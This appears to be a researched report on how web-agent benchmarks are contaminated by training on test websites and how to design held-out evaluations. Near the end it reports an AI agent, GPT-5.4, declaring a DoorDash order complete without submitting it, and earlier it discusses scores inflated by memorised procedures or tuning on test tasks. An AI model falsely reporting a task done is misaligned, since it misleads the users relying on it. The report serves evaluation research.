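An agent can know a site's facts without knowing how to operate it, and vice versa. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed how far memorized procedures alone can go. For each task, they recorded one successful sequence of actions by a strong model and wrote a script that replays it without looking at the screen.

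| Benchmark | Model (%) | Replay script (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software, fixed starting state) | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (phone apps, fixed starting state) | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld (phone apps, varied data, theme and starting state) | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The script can outperform the model it copies because it needs only one successful attempt. If a model completes a task 30% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The script then succeeds every time as long as nothing changes. The experiment used desktop and phone software, but WebArena also resets its websites to the same state before each test, so a similar script should do well there.

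This shows that an agent can score high on a fixed site by learning only the right clicks, though not that any real agent has done so on these benchmarks. Varying the data and the starting state exposes this kind of memory. A closed-book test misses it because the script contains no answers.

Which kind of memory matters depends on what the score is meant to show.

| Claim | Memory that would undermine it | Useful check |
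|---|---|---|
| The agent can find information that it doesn't already have | content | closed-book test, or changed facts |
| The agent can operate an unfamiliar website | procedure | overlap audit, or changed layout and starting state |
| The agent works well on popular websites | neither, while the sites stay the same | a repeat test after a redesign |
| One training method teaches general web skills better than another | either, if one agent has more of it | overlap audit of both training sets |

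A closed-book test can miss an agent's familiarity with a website. In the search for a refundable room in Lisbon, the cheapest room changes daily, so a model has no useful answer to remember and would fail the test. But an agent that had practised on Booking a thousand times would know where the calendar and the cancellation filter are. A tester would learn little from its closed-book score about how it would do on a small hotel's own website, and would need to audit its training data or change the booking site's layout.

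## How are websites held out when the training data are known?

Developers who control their training data can choose the test websites before training and exclude every task on them from that data. This website-level split prevents overlap between training and test websites, whereas an audit finds it after training. The agent is then site-unseen with respect to the data the developers split, but its base model may have learned about the test websites earlier.

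### The split as a procedure

1. Pool the tasks from every source, including tasks that a model generated from other tasks.
2. For each task, list every website it needs, not just the one where it starts.
3. Group related websites, for example by owner or by platform.
4. Draw some groups at random for testing, and a few others for choosing settings.
5. Delete from the training pool every task that needs a site in a drawn group.
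6. Remove from the test set every task that also needs a site outside the test groups.

A task goes in the test set if every website group it needs is a test group. It goes in the training set if it needs no test group and no group reserved for choosing settings. A task that needs both a test site and a training site goes in neither set.

Suppose the draw picks Amazon and arXiv, the archive of research papers, as test groups.

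| Task | Websites it needs | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest kettle on amazon.com | Amazon | test |
| Track an order on amazon.in | Amazon | test |
| Count the undergraduates at the university that runs arXiv | arXiv and Cornell | neither |
| Find the start of term at Cornell | Cornell | training |
| Book a room in Lisbon | Booking | training |

If tasks had been drawn at random instead of websites, the kettle task could have ended up in the test set and the order-tracking task in the training set. The agent would then have trained on Amazon before being tested on it.

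Developers should draw the groups of websites before they write any training tasks. Otherwise the test tasks can shape the training data, as they did for MolmoWeb, whose developers used benchmark tasks as examples. Separate groups are needed for choosing settings because developers usually train many versions of an agent and keep the best. If they compare the versions on the test websites, the final score partly reflects how well the chosen version happened to suit those sites.

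### WebGym

Bai and colleagues used a website-level split for WebGym, which merges ten existing task sets. Their test set has 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and they deleted every training task on those sites, leaving the 292,092 training tasks described earlier. The pooled success rate therefore equals the average over websites, and no large site can dominate it. However, a single task can't show how well the agent handles a particular site.

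They did not hold out a whole benchmark because benchmarks share many websites. Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web, for example, both reuse tasks from the original Mind2Web, so an agent trained on one would find many familiar sites in the other. To keep a held-out benchmark's websites unseen, they would have had to remove those sites from all the other sources. Testing on WebVoyager's sites would have meant removing most or all of the 128,499 PAE-WebVoyager tasks.

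Their choice makes the scores harder to compare with other work. Most teams publish results on named benchmarks, so Bai and colleagues had to run other models on their test set themselves. Online-Mind2Web scores for agents trained on WebGym are also contaminated, because WebGym contains that benchmark's tasks.

The split also depends on correct website labels. Some sources don't name a website for each task, so GPT-4o inferred one, and a wrong guess could leave a test site in the training data. Tasks that span several websites can cause the same problem. In the arXiv question in the table above, a held-out task shown by Bai and colleagues, the agent finds the answer on Cornell's website. Deleting the training tasks labelled arXiv would not delete those on Cornell's website.

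The success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads screenshots, rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on the unseen sites after reinforcement learning on live websites. The table shows the results for successive training setups.

| Training setup | Best success rate on the test sites (%) |
|---|---|
| No training on WebGym | 26.2 |
| Half of the subject areas removed, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0 |
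| All subject areas, same mix of difficulty | 34.5 |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9 |
| Tasks of every difficulty, drawn uniformly | 38.2 |
| Same, with fewer steps allowed per training task | 42.9 |

To test breadth, Bai and colleagues randomly removed half of the 24 subject areas from the training set, which left 53% of the tasks. The agent trained on all areas scored 3.5 points higher, a difference of about 41 of the 1,167 test tasks. Repeated training tasks can't explain much of this gap, because each agent made about 36,000 attempts and even the narrower pool had about 150,000 tasks. The test set still covered all the subject areas, so the narrower agent was probably tested on many sites in areas it had not trained on. It still scored 4.8 points higher than the untrained model, a larger gain than the 3.5 points from the extra breadth.

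The result for easy tasks also suggests that variety helps. About 80% of WebGym's tasks are easy, and they cover far more websites than the hard ones. When training favoured harder tasks, the agent trained repeatedly on a smaller pool of tasks, and its score on the test sites began to fall after roughly 36,000 to 42,000 attempts. Bai and colleagues interpret this as overfitting.

The scores in the table are probably somewhat too high, since each is the highest score a setup reached on the test set during training. Bai and colleagues also chose the later setups by comparing results on the same test sites. Using a separate group of websites for both choices would have avoided the problem. The gain of 16.7 points is too large to be due only to chance, but some of the smaller gains could be.

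Bai and colleagues also tested two older OpenAI models. GPT-4o completed 27.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5 completed 29.8% of a random sample of 300. These scores are only roughly comparable with the trained agent's because both OpenAI models clicked on numbered boxes, while Qwen3-VL gave screen coordinates.

### Does practice on some websites help on others?

WebGym's result suggests that it does, but the benefit depends on what the agent practises. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested this on MiniWeb, a collection of 65 working websites that a coding agent built and people checked. Each site imitates a familiar kind of service, such as flight booking or a phone catalogue. The team set aside 13 sites before generating any training data and trained on the other 52.

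Their training data consisted mainly of 3,128 short trajectories, most of which cover a single interaction, such as setting a filter or uploading a file. After training on them, Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on 103 single-interaction tasks from the held-out sites rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. Its success rate barely changed on 62 complete tasks from the same sites, and it fell on all three outside benchmarks. One of these, WebArena-Lite, is a smaller selection of WebArena tasks.

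| Agent | Held-out MiniWeb sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| One model, trained on single interactions | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner with executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Planner with executor trained on single interactions | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

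The trained model had learned to stop too soon because most of its training examples ended after one interaction. Its median attempt on Online-Mind2Web fell from 100 steps to 14. Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed the final "done" step from the training examples and trained again. The new model no longer stopped early, but it completed only 34.4% of the held-out tasks because it had been trained on the parts of a task and not on combining them.

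Adding the planner described earlier solved much of this. The planner is an untrained copy of the model that gives instructions to a trained copy, called the executor. Together they completed 58.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 38.7% for the single untrained model. The planner alone accounts for 6.5 points of that 19.4-point gain, and training the executor added the other 12.9. Comparing only the two percentages would attribute the planner's contribution to training.

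Transfer depends on more than the choice of training sites. An executor trained on the same number of steps, taken from whole tasks on the same 52 websites, reached only 47.8%.

MiniWeb's 13 held-out sites are less new to a trained agent than unrelated websites would be. All 65 MiniWeb sites share a fictional city and company, and the same coding agent wrote them, so they probably have similar layouts. Three of the 62 test tasks also use a training site, such as the shared email service, so a strict split would drop them.

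Two training sites also reuse forum and GitLab data from WebArena, which overlaps with WebArena-Lite, one of the outside benchmarks. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed the forum and GitLab tasks from that benchmark, the full agent's lead over the single untrained model fell only from 9.3 points to 8.9. Training the executor raised success on GitLab from 21.1% to 35.6% but lowered it on the forum from 43.9% to 40.4%. The shared data can't explain the overall gain, although it may have helped on GitLab.

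### Training on recreated websites

Chae and colleagues had a coding agent build working copies of real websites from screenshots, each with its own database. This took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site, including the writing of its tasks. A language model wrote about 50 tasks for each copy, each with a program to check the result. People who inspected a sample judged that 90% of the tasks were possible and that the checking program gave the right verdict 76% of the time. The web agent then attempted the tasks, and the team fine-tuned it on the attempts that passed.

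On WebArena-Lite, this raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 7.88% to 13.94% and that of a small LLaMA model from 3.03% to 12.73%. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 4.17% to 23.81% on the forum but fell slightly on GitLab, so an average over five sites can hide large differences in transfer.

These results are consistent with the earlier remark that overlap explains the LLaMA model's gain from Agent Data Protocol on Online-Mind2Web. On that benchmark, the collection helped almost as much as the recreated websites did, but on WebArena-Lite it added only 6.06 points, compared with 9.70 for the recreated websites.

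But WebArena-Lite may overlap with the training data too. Chae and colleagues say the collection includes the NNetNav dataset, and Lù and Reddy list WebArena and the live web as sources of NNetNav's trajectories. A better test of the remark would be to remove every Online-Mind2Web site from the collection and retrain the LLaMA model.

The recreated sites need the same scrutiny. Chae and colleagues say they excluded sites in the test benchmarks, but they also say they chose 149 sites by consulting the lists in Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web. Both statements can be true if they removed the overlapping sites later. The paper doesn't clearly explain how those 149 sites relate to the 97 training sites.

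Their agents generally improved on both benchmarks as the number of recreated sites grew. But each added site also brings about 50 new tasks, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more websites from that of more practice. WebGym's experiment on subject areas is more informative here because it compared agents after similar numbers of attempts.

### Choosing which steps to train on

More training data from other websites doesn't always help. The *Weasel* team tested this with AgentTrek, a collection of trajectories that a model produced by following web tutorials. They selected the most useful steps within each trajectory by maximising

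Σⱼ Φ(j) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ D(i, j)

where both sums run over the selected steps. Φ(j) measures how closely the page at step j matches the goal in meaning. D(i, j) measures how different two steps are, either in their pages or in the model's reasoning and action. The number λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. The method starts with the best pair of steps and keeps adding the step that raises the total most.

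The team also cut each page down to the elements around the one the agent should click. They trained several models on about 10,000 selected steps and tested them on WebArena-Lite and on WorkArena's basic tasks, which run on ServiceNow. The table compares their success rates (%) with those of models trained on all 52,000 steps or on a random 10,000.

| Model and training data | WebArena-Lite | WorkArena, basic tasks |
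|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all steps | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random 10,000 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, selected 10,000 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 16.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, all steps | 17.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random 10,000 | 16.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected 10,000 | 21.2 | 38.8 |

Training Qwen3-8B on every step took 88.5 hours and slightly lowered its score on WorkArena, while training on the selected steps took 8.3 hours and raised it. The method selects steps within each trajectory, so it removes repeated steps but keeps the range of websites. This may be why it transfers better, although the experiment didn't vary the number of websites.

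Besides selecting training steps, the team had Qwen3-8B rewrite the reasoning in the training examples in its own style. Selection without rewriting raised the model's WebArena-Lite score only from 16.4% to 17.0%. With rewriting but randomly chosen steps, the score reached 18.2%.

*Weasel* calls these tests "zero-shot transfer" because the agents were not trained further on the benchmarks. The test sites are self-hosted copies or dedicated systems, so trajectories collected on the live web are very unlikely to include those exact sites. But people write many tutorials about GitLab and ServiceNow, and AgentTrek may include some. To rule out this overlap, a tester would have to compare the software behind the training and test sites as well as their addresses.

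### Correcting the seen-unseen gap

The difference between an agent's success rates on training websites and held-out websites overstates how much it depends on familiar sites if the held-out websites are harder. Testing a model trained on neither group can show how much harder the held-out websites are.

Suppose an agent completes 65% of tasks on its training websites and 42% on held-out ones. Before training, the same model completed 40% and 30%.

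| | Seen sites | Unseen sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 65 | 42 | 23 |
| Untrained model | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Gain from training | 25 | 12 | 13 |

The raw gap is 23 points, but the model already had a gap of 10 points before it trained on any of the sites. The corrected gap is

G = (Tₛ − Tᵤ) − (Uₛ − Uᵤ)

where T and U are the success rates of the trained and untrained model, and the subscripts s and u stand for seen and unseen sites. Here G is 23 − 10 = 13 points, which is the part that exposure to the training websites explains. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

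The correction assumes that, without exposure to the seen sites, training would have raised success by the same number of points on both groups. In the example, general web skills added 12 points on the unseen sites, so the correction assumes they also added 12 on the seen sites. But general skills may instead multiply the success rate, in this case by 42/30 = 1.4. They alone would then raise success on the seen sites from 40% to 56%, and exposure would explain only 9 of the 23 points.

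A random draw of websites makes the assumption more believable, because the two groups differ only by chance before training. It is less believable when the developers choose the held-out sites by subject or take them from a different benchmark. The trained and untrained models also need the same harness. For example, MiniWeb's planner with a trained executor should be compared with the same planner with an untrained executor.

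Lù and Reddy's experiment shows how much these choices matter. They distilled Gemini 3 Pro into a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by fine-tuning it on Gemini's trajectories from the six WebArena sites. Gemini wrote the tasks while playing 250 invented users and added hints about the expected results. The hints helped the judge filter the attempts but were not included in the small model's training data. They then tested the small model on WebArena and four other benchmarks, including WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on ServiceNow, and MiniWoB, which has small pages that test basic skills such as typing and selecting.

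| Benchmark | Agent trained on its sites? | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | yes, but on other tasks | 31.0 | 41.5 | 10.5 |
| VisualWebArena | on some of them | 28.5 | 33.9 | 5.4 |
| WorkArena, basic tasks | no | 33.3 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| WorkArena++, longer tasks | no | 2.2 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| MiniWoB | no | 63.2 | 69.0 | 5.8 |

If WorkArena++ is the unseen test, the corrected gap is only 3.0 points, because 28.8 points of the raw gap (41.5 − 9.7 = 31.8) existed before training. The raw gap alone would make this look like a near-total failure to generalise. If WorkArena's basic tasks are the unseen test, the corrected gap is −7.7 points, because the model gained more on ServiceNow than on the sites it was trained on.

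Even the 3.0 is unreliable, since WorkArena++ includes 57 dashboard tasks that none of the compared models completed, so those tasks can't show any improvement. On the other 128 tasks, the gain was about 11 points, roughly the same as on WebArena. Learning is hard to detect in a model that starts near zero, so a tester should look for unseen sites where the untrained model completes a reasonable share of the tasks.

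The gains on ServiceNow were also uneven. About 35 of the 60 extra successes on WorkArena's basic tasks came from ordering items, where the success rate rose from 57.8% to 96.7%. On tasks that required filtering a list, the success rate stayed at 1.7%. Lù and Reddy suggest that the model learned general skills such as filling in forms and reading tables. The ordering results are consistent with that explanation, but the filtering results show that the training did not teach every common skill in a form that transfers.

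### Leaving out one site at a time

With only a few websites, a single split wastes data and makes the result depend on which sites the developers happen to hold out. A leave-one-site-out test avoids this by training several models. Each model trains on all the websites except one and takes its test on the missing site. With K websites, the score is

(1/K) Σₖ sₖ(M₋ₖ)

where M₋ₖ is the model trained without site k and sₖ is its success rate on that site. If the developers also train a model M on all the sites, they can measure the benefit of exposure directly as the average of sₖ(M) − sₖ(M₋ₖ). Both terms use the same website, so its difficulty cancels out, and the test doesn't need the assumption that seen and unseen sites would have improved equally.

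The comparison needs the two models to have similar amounts of training data, because the model without site k may otherwise do worse just from having less data. In Lù and Reddy's data, this effect should be small. Cutting their 2,322 trajectories to 1,430 lowered the WebArena score by only 1.3 points, and holding out one site would remove fewer trajectories than that, between about 345 and 427. The developers could also add trajectories from the remaining sites to replace the missing ones.

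Related sites should be held out together. In WebArena, the shop and its administration panel run on the same commerce software, so an agent trained on one has an advantage on the other. Lù and Reddy's results on WebArena cover the forum, GitLab, the map and these two shop sites. If the shop sites count as one group, a full test would need five training runs, one on all the sites and four that each leave out one group.

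Their results on VisualWebArena offer a rough preview. The agent had trained on its forum and shop, which come from WebArena, but not on its classified-ads site. Across all 910 tasks, success rose by 13.4 points on the classified ads, compared with 14.1 on the forum and 2.6 on the shop. With only three sites and no model trained without the forum or the shop, these results can't rule out an effect of exposure, but they don't suggest a large one.

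For a larger collection, developers can leave out groups of sites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues could divide MiniWeb's 65 websites into five groups of 13 and train five executors, leaving out a different group each time. Training their executor took about 22 GPU-hours, so training five would take about 110. Every website would be a test site once, and the test could use most of the 369 tasks instead of 62.

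The models in such a test share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent, which complicates confidence intervals. The test estimates how well the training method works on a new website, not how well one finished model does. If the developers release a model trained on all the sites, the collection has no unseen websites left to test it on.

### Exposure that remains after the split

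A split can remove websites only from data that the developers control. The Qwen3 models got strong results with their original prompt before any training on WebGym, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier training on data from web environments. "Untrained" in these experiments therefore means only that the researchers had not yet added their own training. Some of the 1,167 test sites may have been in the earlier data.

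Comparing the model before and after training corrects for this only partly, because the new training may help the model use what it learned earlier. Newly built websites also reduce the problem but don't remove it. Five of MiniWeb's 13 held-out sites contain public data, such as phone specifications from GSMArena, which may have been in a model's training data. The other eight contain invented data. Pham-Dinh and colleagues could report results for the two kinds separately to see whether knowledge of the content makes a difference. Even the sites with invented data resemble known services, though. The dating site, for example, imitates Tinder, so a model trained on text about Tinder can roughly predict how the site works.

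A developer that pretrains its own model could extend the split to its pretraining text by removing every page that comes from the test websites. Forum threads, tutorials and news articles about those sites would remain, and they would be difficult to remove because a page can describe a website without linking to it.

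## How can a model with undisclosed training data be tested?

Someone testing a commercial model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't know which websites it was trained on, can't retrain it with some websites held out, and has no version from before its web training to compare it with. MolmoWeb 2 is easier to examine because Ai2 released the weights and training data for all three sizes, so another team could remove a group of websites from the data and retrain the agent.

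Without access to the training data, the tester can only choose test websites that the developer is unlikely to have used in training. The options are private sites, sites that opened after training ended, obscure live sites, and sites that researchers build for the test.

### Private sites

Only the owner and invited users can access a private site, such as a hospital's internal ordering system. Web crawlers can't read its pages and model vendors can't easily copy it, so a tester can usually rule out that the model trained on text from the site, trajectories on it or a replica of it. The underlying software may still be familiar to the model if it is a common product such as ServiceNow. Owners often replace real records with invented ones before giving a tester access, which makes the test site tidier than the one employees use.

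Testing also exposes the site to the model's developer. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives every page the agent opens. A contract can forbid training on those pages, but the tester can't check that the developer complies. The first test of a developer's models on a site is therefore the least likely to be contaminated by training on its pages.

Other researchers can't repeat a test on sites they can't open. One compromise is to publish some of the sites and keep the rest private. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) does this with a benchmark in which coding agents build 17 web products, eight of which are in the public release. The same division would suit web agents, and it would give the tester a way to detect contamination. If older models score equally well on the public and private sites, but a model trained after publication scores 15 points higher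 on the public ones, that model has probably trained on them.

### Sites that opened after training

A website that did not exist when a developer collected a model's training text cannot be in that text. Developers often state a cut-off date for this text, but the date may not cover later stages of training. Suppose a model has a cut-off of January 2026 and is released in June. A site that opened in March is too new for the pretraining text, but the developer may have trained the model on live websites in April. A site that opened in July cannot have been used in training, provided that the tester uses the June version and not a later update under the same name.

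The tester also has to confirm that the site is new. Registration records and security certificates show when an address came into use, but an old site can move to a new address. Searching for some of the site's text elsewhere on the web would catch many such moves.

These sites are real, but they aren't representative of the web. They over-represent young businesses, and many probably run on the same shop and booking platforms as older sites. They also stop being new once the developer trains its next model, so the tester has to keep finding others, as with the recent facts in LiveBrowseComp.

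### Many obscure live sites

Testing a model on obscure live websites does not rule out prior exposure, but heavy practice on those sites is unlikely. A village hotel's booking page may well appear in a web crawl, and a training set may include a practice task on it, since the InSTA-v3 tasks alone cover more than 146,000 websites. But few developers would pay $20,000 for a copy of that page or write 10,000 tasks for it.

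Using many such sites limits how much undetected training exposure can raise the average score. If 10 of 200 test sites were in the training data, and this raised the agent's success on them by 20 points, the average over all 200 would rise by only one point. In a benchmark of 15 famous websites, all 15 could have been in the training data.

Testing agents on real businesses' websites can cause practical problems, such as leaving a hotel with a false booking. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having a person first complete each task and identify the final request, which is the browser message that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent later sends that request, the software records its contents and blocks it. In a check on human runs of all 153 tasks, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

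The method needs a person to go through every site by hand, which would take a lot of work for hundreds of obscure sites. It also excludes tasks that have several irreversible steps or require a code sent by phone. ClawBench's 144 live sites are not obscure, because the team started from websites that participants said they used regularly.

### Sites built for the test

With a newly built site, the tester can rule out any earlier contact with that exact site and grade the result with a program. How much realism is lost depends on how the team builds the site, and language models now do much of the building.

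*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents to produce a benchmark without human annotation. A planning agent receives a subject area, such as consumer transactions, and one of three difficulty levels. One model drafts the task, with its randomness set high to encourage variety, and another checks the logic and revises the draft. The plan includes a rating from 1 to 3 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, including how deep the tested agent must navigate and how much reasoning it needs.

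A generating agent then looks at real websites for design ideas, collects real data such as product information and news text, and writes the pages. The site runs inside the browser from ordinary files, so a tester can start it by opening a file. The tested agent might read the answers in these files, so the generating agent encrypts the data and scrambles the code. A refining agent fixes faults and adds cookie notices, pop-up advertisements and network delays.

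The grader checks only the final result. For some tasks, this is a value, such as a price. For others, it is a code that the site computes from the agent's actions. If the task were to order two blue kettles with a coupon, only the right order would produce the right code. Yuan and colleagues also use deceptive error codes, so a wrong order presumably produces a code that also looks valid.

Finally, a validating agent follows the written solution in a real browser and checks that it reaches the stored answer within 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed (74.1%). The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each model completed, for a selection of the tested models. Except where noted, the models received both screenshots and the page's code.

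| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 82.1 | 58.0 | 75.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 74.7 | 48.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.4 | 73.5 | 44.0 | 67.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.4 | 68.2 | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 65.9 | 31.1 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no screenshots | 80.1 | 61.8 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.4 | 50.3 | 20.1 | 48.3 |

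Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are useful mainly as evidence about the method. The top six models score within about 6 points of each other on easy tasks but are spread over 29 points on hard ones, so a benchmark of easy generated sites would make them look nearly equal.

The validating agent may also make the benchmark easier. Along with broken tasks, it could remove tasks that a person can do but an AI agent can't, such as one that depends on an awkward slider. The sites' real data are another problem, because a model may already know a product's price or a date in a news story. Yuan and colleagues found that agents scored higher on average on tasks about finding information (56.9%) than on consumer transactions (48.3%), partly, they suggest, because the information tasks resemble pretraining data. A closed-book test would show how many answers the models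 already knew.

### Websites as finite-state machines

In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gain tighter control by writing down a site's logic before its pages. They describe each site as a finite-state machine, a list of the situations a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. A state s = (p, σ) consists of the current page p and the values σ of its variables, such as the search text, the filters and the contents of the basket. An action a leads to a new state T(s, a). If the state doesn't meet the action's precondition, nothing changes and T(s, a) = s.

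A page that sells a shirt in three sizes and four colours has (3 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 20 combinations, counting "not chosen yet" as an option for each. "Add to basket" works only after the shopper has chosen both a size and a colour, which is the case in 12 of them. The task "buy a medium blue shirt" succeeds if the basket variable ends up holding that shirt, so no judge has to interpret a screenshot.

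GPT-5.1 writes the rules, checks them and revises them until every goal state is reachable. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the pages. A program finds the shortest route to each goal by exploring every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. It replays every route on the finished site and discards those that fail because the pages don't match the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an instruction for each surviving route.

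The team produced 29 sites and 11,663 working trajectories, which average 21.9 steps. Writing the rules and pages cost about $109, or less than $4 per site. These sites are less realistic than live ones because they always behave as specified. On a live site, another customer can take the last room halfway through a booking.

### Simulated worlds with many applications

Some newer benchmarks connect many sites built for testing. *MYPCBENCH* has 17 simulated web applications on a fictional user's desktop, because tests on the live web can't easily cover sites that require a login or personal information. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) has a larger simulated world, with 70 web applications and 194 background services. Its 32 everyday projects come from people with varied backgrounds, and each can take thousands of steps. Later steps depend on earlier decisions. For example, a trip's dates determine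 the hotel, the budget and the messages to send.

Grading uses an average of 195 criteria per project. The best model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, and no model finished a whole project.

Much of the difficulty behind the 31.5% result comes from the length of the projects and the links between their parts, so the figure is not a frontier model's success rate on an unfamiliar website. When the researchers ran some of the subtasks on their own, with the same applications and scoring, the models did substantially better than within a complete project.

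### Do models already know what generated sites look like?

A newly built site can still closely resemble existing ones. AutoWebWorld's generator receives the name of a real website as a style guide, and one of its sites imitates GitHub. WebForge's generator consults real sites. A coding model also tends to repeat certain design choices, such as where it puts the search box, and a tested model from the same company may share those tendencies. A Gemini model might therefore have an advantage on AutoWebWorld's pages, which another Gemini model wrote.

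As with shops on a familiar platform, this matters mainly if the score is meant to show that an agent can work out an unusual interface. The TimeWarp results suggest that an agent may do well on typical layouts but fail on an unusual one.

As a check, testers could have people design sites with their own layouts, without consulting a well-known site, and compare agents' scores on these with their scores on generated sites that people find equally easy. A copy of a commercial site often costs $20,000. At that price, a hundred human-designed sites would cost $2 million, although simple ones should be cheaper. Ten or twenty might be enough to reveal a large difference. Testers can also reduce the same-family advantage at little cost by using generators from several companies and reporting the results for each separately.

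### When the generator becomes training data

Publishing a generator creates another problem, because AI developers can use it to make training data. Wu and colleagues released their sites and trajectories both as training data and as a benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on about 16,000 steps from this data completed 27.42% of WebVoyager tasks within 15 steps, and its scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web rose with the amount of synthetic data. Any model trained after February 2026 may have been trained on those 29 sites, and its developer could have used the same method to generate thousands more.

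The tester can publish the method and keep the particular sites secret. This usually means using private seeds (the starting values that determine a generator's random choices) and a private list of subjects and invented data. A seed alone may not reproduce a language model's output, so the tester should also save the finished sites. The tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the files before the test to prove that they did not swap sites after seeing the scores.

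Private seeds prevent a model from memorising the test sites but not from learning the generator's style. An agent that has practised on ten thousand WebForge sites might learn that tasks often end when a code appears, and look for the code. Changing the generator itself, or adding sites from a source no developer has had access to, deals with this better.

Regularly releasing new tasks also helps. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers, phones and the web, appears in numbered waves of 300 tasks. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard has a second set of 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. But a new set is rarely exactly as hard as the old one. One model completed 24 of the 130 newer ClawBench tasks (18.5%), which can't be compared with another model's score on the original 153. To compare scores across versions, testers have to run some of the same models on both sets at about the same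 time.

### What frontier agents score on live websites

Online-Mind2Web was hard for most agents in 2025. Xue and colleagues found that frontier agents scored far lower on it than in their published WebVoyager results. Yuan and colleagues report that the agent from Browser Use, a web-agent software company, fell from about 90% on WebVoyager to 30% on Online-Mind2Web.

By August 2026 the benchmark was nearly saturated. *Computer-use leaderboards*, maintained by the competing agent developer Yutori, lists an agent from Hark at 97.7% under human grading (293 of 300 tasks). Hark's announcement reported scores of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 84.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

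Models scored much lower on two broad tests from April 2026. ClawBench's tasks include ordering food and filling in long application forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed 33.3% of the tasks. A typical task in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) requires several websites, for example to find a recipe, check a pot's colour in a shop and choose a video. Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement on 44.5% of its 200 tasks.

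The table lists these results with what an outsider can establish about training on the test websites.

| Test | Agent | Success (%) | Reported by | Training on the test websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Hark | 97.7 | August 2026 | unknown |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browser Use Cloud | 97 | July 2026 | unknown |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | August 2026 | unknown |
| Online-Mind2Web | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1 | August 2026 | unknown |
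| Online-Mind2Web | MolmoWeb 2, largest version | 75.3 | December 2026 | training data public, so outsiders can check |
| Odysseys | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | April 2026 | unknown |
| Odysseys | GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | April 2026 | unknown |
| ClawBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | April 2026 | unknown |
| ClawBench | GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | April 2026 | unknown |

The OSU NLP Group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, asks developers not to train on it, but the request can't be enforced, and WebGym includes the benchmark's tasks. Many of the tasks were also public before the benchmark existed. Careerflow describes it as a mix of Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live tasks plus 75 new ones, so up to 225 of its 300 tasks come from the older sets.

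Browser Use discloses more than most about its harness. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, co-founder Müller explains that the company had a coding agent repeatedly change the harness, run evaluations and keep the improvements. The largest gain came from letting the browser agent write Python code to read pages. When merging changes, Müller spent most of the time rejecting those that fitted only particular tasks. The process used only a training set of tasks, and Müller reports gains on older datasets outside it. But Müller doesn't say whether the training set included Online-Mind2Web's tasks. If it did, the 97% score is partly the result of tuning on the test.

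Müller notes that OpenAI published GPT-5.4's score without the judge, the harness or the results for each task. Independent checks are also becoming rarer, since Princeton's leaderboard for *Online-Mind2Web* has stopped adding new models.

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8%, 33.5% and 6.5% on three tests, so a single score is a poor guide to how an agent will perform on a new website. All three tests consist mostly of public websites that people use, so unfamiliar sites can't be the main reason the scores differ. The ClawBench failures point to other causes. *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that GPT-5.4 ended its own attempt on 85 of the 153 tasks. In one, it found McDonald's on DoorDash, put a Big Mac in the basket and declared the order complete without submitting it. Other agents ran into checks designed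 to block bots.

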